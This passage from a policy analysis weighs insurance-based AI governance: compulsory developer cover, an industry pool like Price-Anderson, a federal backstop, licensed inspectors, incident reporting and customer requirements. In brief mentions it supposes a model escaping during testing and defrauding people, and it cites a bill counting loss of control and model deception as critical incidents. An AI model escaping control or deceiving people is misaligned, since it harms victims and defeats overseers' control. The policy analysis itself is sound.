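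Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about pricing apply here too, because an insurer may be unable to tell which developer is more careful. Trout answers that insurers can still require safeguards, and that even a crude premium based on the scale of a developer's operations would at least discourage deploying too much too soon. This is a reasonable argument for using insurance to slow deployment, but a weaker one for requiring evaluation, since tests are least reliable for the rare disasters that the narrow mandate covers. The mandate would also do nothing about ordinary losses, such as the retailer's misdirected payment.

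*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to carry insurance for whatever harm private insurers can afford to cover. The insurer would renew the policy each year and reassess the developer after a major change, such as starting a new training run or releasing a model for anyone to download. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that the insurer could pay its claims, neither of which requires expertise in AI.

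Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor once losses exceed what it can pay. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. That might improve the assessments, but it would add to the legal risk that already makes some insurers reluctant to inspect.

Requiring developers to buy liability insurance achieves little if courts later decide that they owe nothing. Trout favours making developers pay for certain catastrophes even if they weren't careless. He points to workers' compensation laws, which in the 1910s made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also changed over those years, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

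### How the nuclear industry shares a large loss

A mutual with few members would struggle to pay for a disaster. If five developers each paid it $160 million a year, a single $2 billion claim would use up two and a half years of everyone's premiums. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, which private insurers would not fully cover. Its answer was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now divides the cost of an accident into layers:

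1. The power company's own insurance pays first, up to $500 million for each site.
2. If that isn't enough, the owners of all the country's large reactors each pay a share of the rest, no matter whose plant had the accident. Together they can owe more than $10 billion.
3. The law limits the industry's liability to those two layers. Congress has promised to consider how to compensate victims for anything beyond them.

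*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches an AI version, which CSIS describes as having about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Suppose five developers belonged to the pool and one of them caused $8 billion of harm. Its insurer would pay $500 million, and each developer would pay $1.5 billion. Four of them would be paying for harm they didn't cause, so the developers would have good reason to insist on thorough tests of each other's models before an accident.

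In the pool, the developer that caused the harm pays only $1.5 billion, like the other four. If it could have afforded the whole $7.5 billion, sharing the bill would give it less reason to be careful, though charging it a larger share would help. The pool would also have to collect the money just after a disaster, when customers and investors might be abandoning all five companies.

### A government backstop

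Some losses might be too large even for an industry pool. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout recounts that major construction projects then stalled because bank loans often required the cover. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the cost of very large attacks. The programme caps total payments at $100 billion a year, according to Weil.

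A government backstop for AI would make correlated losses cheaper to insure. The insurer in section 6, whose 1,000 customers all rely on one model, faces a $1 billion loss about once in 100 years. The capital it needs costs $80 million a year, or $80,000 a policy. If the government paid everything above $200 million, that cost would fall to $16,000 a policy.

But the insurer would also have less reason to prevent the loss. Suppose it could pay $3 million a year for backups and approval steps that would cut the loss from $1 billion to $100 million.

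| | Insurer's expected claims without the backups | With the backups | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| Government pays above $200 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The insurer would pay for the backups if there were no government backstop, but with the backstop, they cost the insurer three times what they save it. The government could correct this by requiring backups as a condition of its support, or by charging more to insurers whose customers lack them.

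CSIS prefers layers like those of Price-Anderson, with federal money above the industry's own. It notes a warning in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the terrorism programme works in practice as a subsidy. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But as the example shows, a promise to pay can change how insurers behave even if no disaster occurs. Trout's case for a backstop is stronger. The government would probably rescue victims and important companies anyway, so it might as well set conditions in advance.

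Congress would also need to define the kind of failure that triggers payment. Merck and its insurers disputed whether $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya attack resulted from an act of war, and settled only in January 2024. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the backstop but wait for better data before using it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of developers' models in the meantime.

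### Inspectors licensed by the government

The proposals so far rely on insurers to test AI systems or hire someone who can. Governments could instead license private organizations to examine developers. Insurers could then use the results even if a developer refused to open its model to each of them. CSIS recommends such organizations in a paper funded by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea.

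In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, sets out a voluntary version. A government commission would license several competing inspectors, each with its own technical standards. A developer that took part would have an audit every year. In return, victims could not sue it for injuries or losses caused by other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. It would remain liable for its own use of its models, for example if one escaped during testing and defrauded people.

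Ball compares AI to the telephone network. A fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer likewise can't be responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose tool. He also worries that a single court ruling could set the rules for the whole industry.

The protection would remove some legal uncertainty, but it could also remove the insurer's reason to prevent misuse. Suppose criminals use a developer's model to steal $50 million a year, and courts would make the developer pay half. Its insurer could then save up to $25 million a year by helping to stop the thefts. If the developer had Ball's protection, the insurer would normally owe nothing, so stopping the thefts would save it nothing. Ball also suggests softer alternatives that would leave the insurer with some money at stake, such as presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care unless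 the victim proves otherwise.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay the inspectors, who would compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. A government could revoke lenient inspectors' licences only if it could judge their technical work, and the main reason for using private inspectors is that governments lack that expertise. Weil would rather have an insurer do the inspection, or hire the inspector, because the insurer pays if the inspection is wrong.

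Under Ball's proposal, if an inspector loses its licence, every developer it certified loses its legal protection, so careful developers should avoid lenient inspectors. But if one inspector had certified most of the industry, the government might hesitate to strip all those companies of protection at once. CSIS adds that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar inspectors' staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they examine. It also points out that an insurer that relies on a certificate still risks its own money on the policy. But the insurer acts as a check on the inspector only if the law leaves the developer liable.

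Several governments have acted on the idea or are considering it. Except where the table notes otherwise, the state entries follow CSIS.

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Up to five licensed inspectors, whose certificates count as evidence in lawsuits | Signed in June 2026, with a pilot starting in July 2027 |
| Ohio | A certified company is presumed not liable for harm in the category inspected | In committee in August 2026 |
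| Virginia | A study of licensed inspectors | Ordered in April 2026 |
| California | Protection from liability for certified developers (SB 813) | Failed, according to Weil, though CSIS describes it as still moving |
| Illinois and New York | Outside audits of frontier developers, without state licensing of the auditors | Enacted |
| United States | Licensed inspectors for the largest developers (FRONTIER Act) | In committee in September 2026 |

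Connecticut's approach seems the most useful for insurers. A certificate can help a careful company in court, but the company can still lose, so its insurer has a reason to care whether the certificate is accurate.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed inspectors would assess developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The inspectors would judge whether each developer had adequate protection against catastrophes, which the bill defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers that spent at least $1 billion and had more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own safety plans.

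The bill also addresses lenient inspection. An inspector would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This would give inspectors a reason to record faults and demand repairs. Fathom praises the threat of revocation, but the threat depends on officials who can recognize poor technical work.

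OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Weil says a simple amendment could connect its inspections to insurance. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that an earlier draft, released in June, also shielded inspectors from liability. Inspectors who could not be sued over bad inspections would have one less reason to avoid bad inspections.

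### Reporting what goes wrong

An insurer also needs data on which tests predict claims. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to collect this data instead of waiting for insurers to do it, and they approve of California's choice in SB 53 to emphasize reporting over liability. They admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require.

This is one of the few points on which Schwarcz and Wolff agree with the AI insurers. CSIS suggests that companies voluntarily report routine incidents to an anonymous database, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could set up without a new law. It also suggests a statute requiring companies in health care and critical infrastructure to report severe incidents.

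The model for the voluntary database is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It removes identifying details from reports and gives those who file them some protection from penalties. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year, many about near misses. Another precedent is medicine's Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits it with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths.

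To set a price, insurers would need to know how many payments AI agents made as well as how many went wrong. If companies report 300 misdirected payments, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 out of 3 million payments but 1 in a million out of 300 million. Insurers would also need to know what had failed. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board to have financial institutions record the source of each failure, how long it took to notice, which control limited the loss, and whether the repair worked. An insurer could then see, for example, whether an approval step had stopped most bad payments. That finding might stay useful longer than the model's failure rate, because the developer will soon replace the model.

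Companies may not report honestly if victims can use the reports against them. A CSIS proposal would keep mandatory reports out of lawsuits and public records requests. That should produce more candid reports, but it could deprive victims of evidence. One compromise would protect the report but leave the underlying logs available to courts.

CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to disclose than software flaws, because learning that an agent approved a fraudulent invoice doesn't help an attacker. A report that included the wording that fooled the agent might help one, but the database could withhold that wording until companies had fixed the problem.

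According to CSIS, an Illinois law from July 2026 gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act defines such incidents as stolen models, catastrophic harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model. These reports could help an insurer that covers developers against disasters, but they would contain almost no information about chatbots that misquote refund rules or agents that pay the wrong supplier.

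### Customers who insist on it

Large customers could create much of the pressure without a new law by buying only from companies whose AI systems are insured and recently tested. CSIS gives an example from shipping, where nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without liability insurance. In 2012, the United States and its allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

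Suppose a bank will use a software company's payment agent only if the company has $5 million of AI cover and an evaluation of the agent. An insurer could no longer win the company's business by skipping the evaluation, because the company would need one for the bank anyway. The company could also spread the cost across its contracts. If it has 30 customers like the bank, a $60,000 evaluation costs $2,000 per contract, although each customer's setup would still need some testing.

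So far, the evidence of such demands is more about testing than insurance. For example, the financial technology company required Accend to get an independent audit before bidding. According to AIUC, the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for financial institutions discusses audit rights, certification and pooled audits, in which several institutions share the work. AIUC doesn't mention an insurance requirement in that guidance. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to require both frontier audits and explicit AI cover when they buy from leading developers, but this isn't current practice.

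Requiring insurance would also protect a customer less than a title policy protects a mortgage lender. The lender has its own policy, which pays it directly. The bank would depend on the software company's liability policy, whose $5 million limit might have to cover every customer. If one fault harmed all 30 customers equally, each would get at most about $167,000. The bank could ask for a separate limit, or for a warranty that pays the customer, like the one Armilla sells. A small retailer couldn't make such demands of a large AI company, but it might benefit if the bank had already made them.

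Customers also need to know what a supplier's policy covers. Lloyd's dealt with this problem in cyber insurance by telling its underwriters, starting in 2020, to state in every policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses. CSIS wants state regulators, working through NAIC, to set a similar deadline for AI. Some insurers would then exclude AI, but customers would at least discover the gap before a loss and could ask for separate cover.

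The table matches each proposal to the obstacle it addresses.

| Proposal | Obstacle it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover for leading developers | Developers can go without insurance or cover only part of the harm | Rare disasters are hard to test for, and smaller losses stay outside the narrow mandate |
| Liability without proof of carelessness | Insurers don't know when developers will have to pay | Lawmakers must decide which harms count and who pays |
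| Industry pool modelled on Price-Anderson | One insurer or mutual can't afford a disaster | Sharing the bill can weaken each developer's own care |
| Government backstop | Correlated losses need too much capital | Insurers have less reason to prevent losses that the government will pay |
| Licensed inspectors | Insurers lack access to models and the expertise to judge them | Developers may choose lenient inspectors, and legal protection can remove the insurer's stake |
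| Incident reporting | Nobody knows which faults and safeguards predict claims | Useful reports need details of use and controls, and current laws focus on severe incidents |
| Customers' contracts | Competitors can win business by skipping the test | Small customers lack bargaining power, and many customers may share one policy limit |
| Clear AI wording in every policy | Customers can't tell whether a policy covers AI | Insurers may respond by excluding AI, which removes their reason to test |
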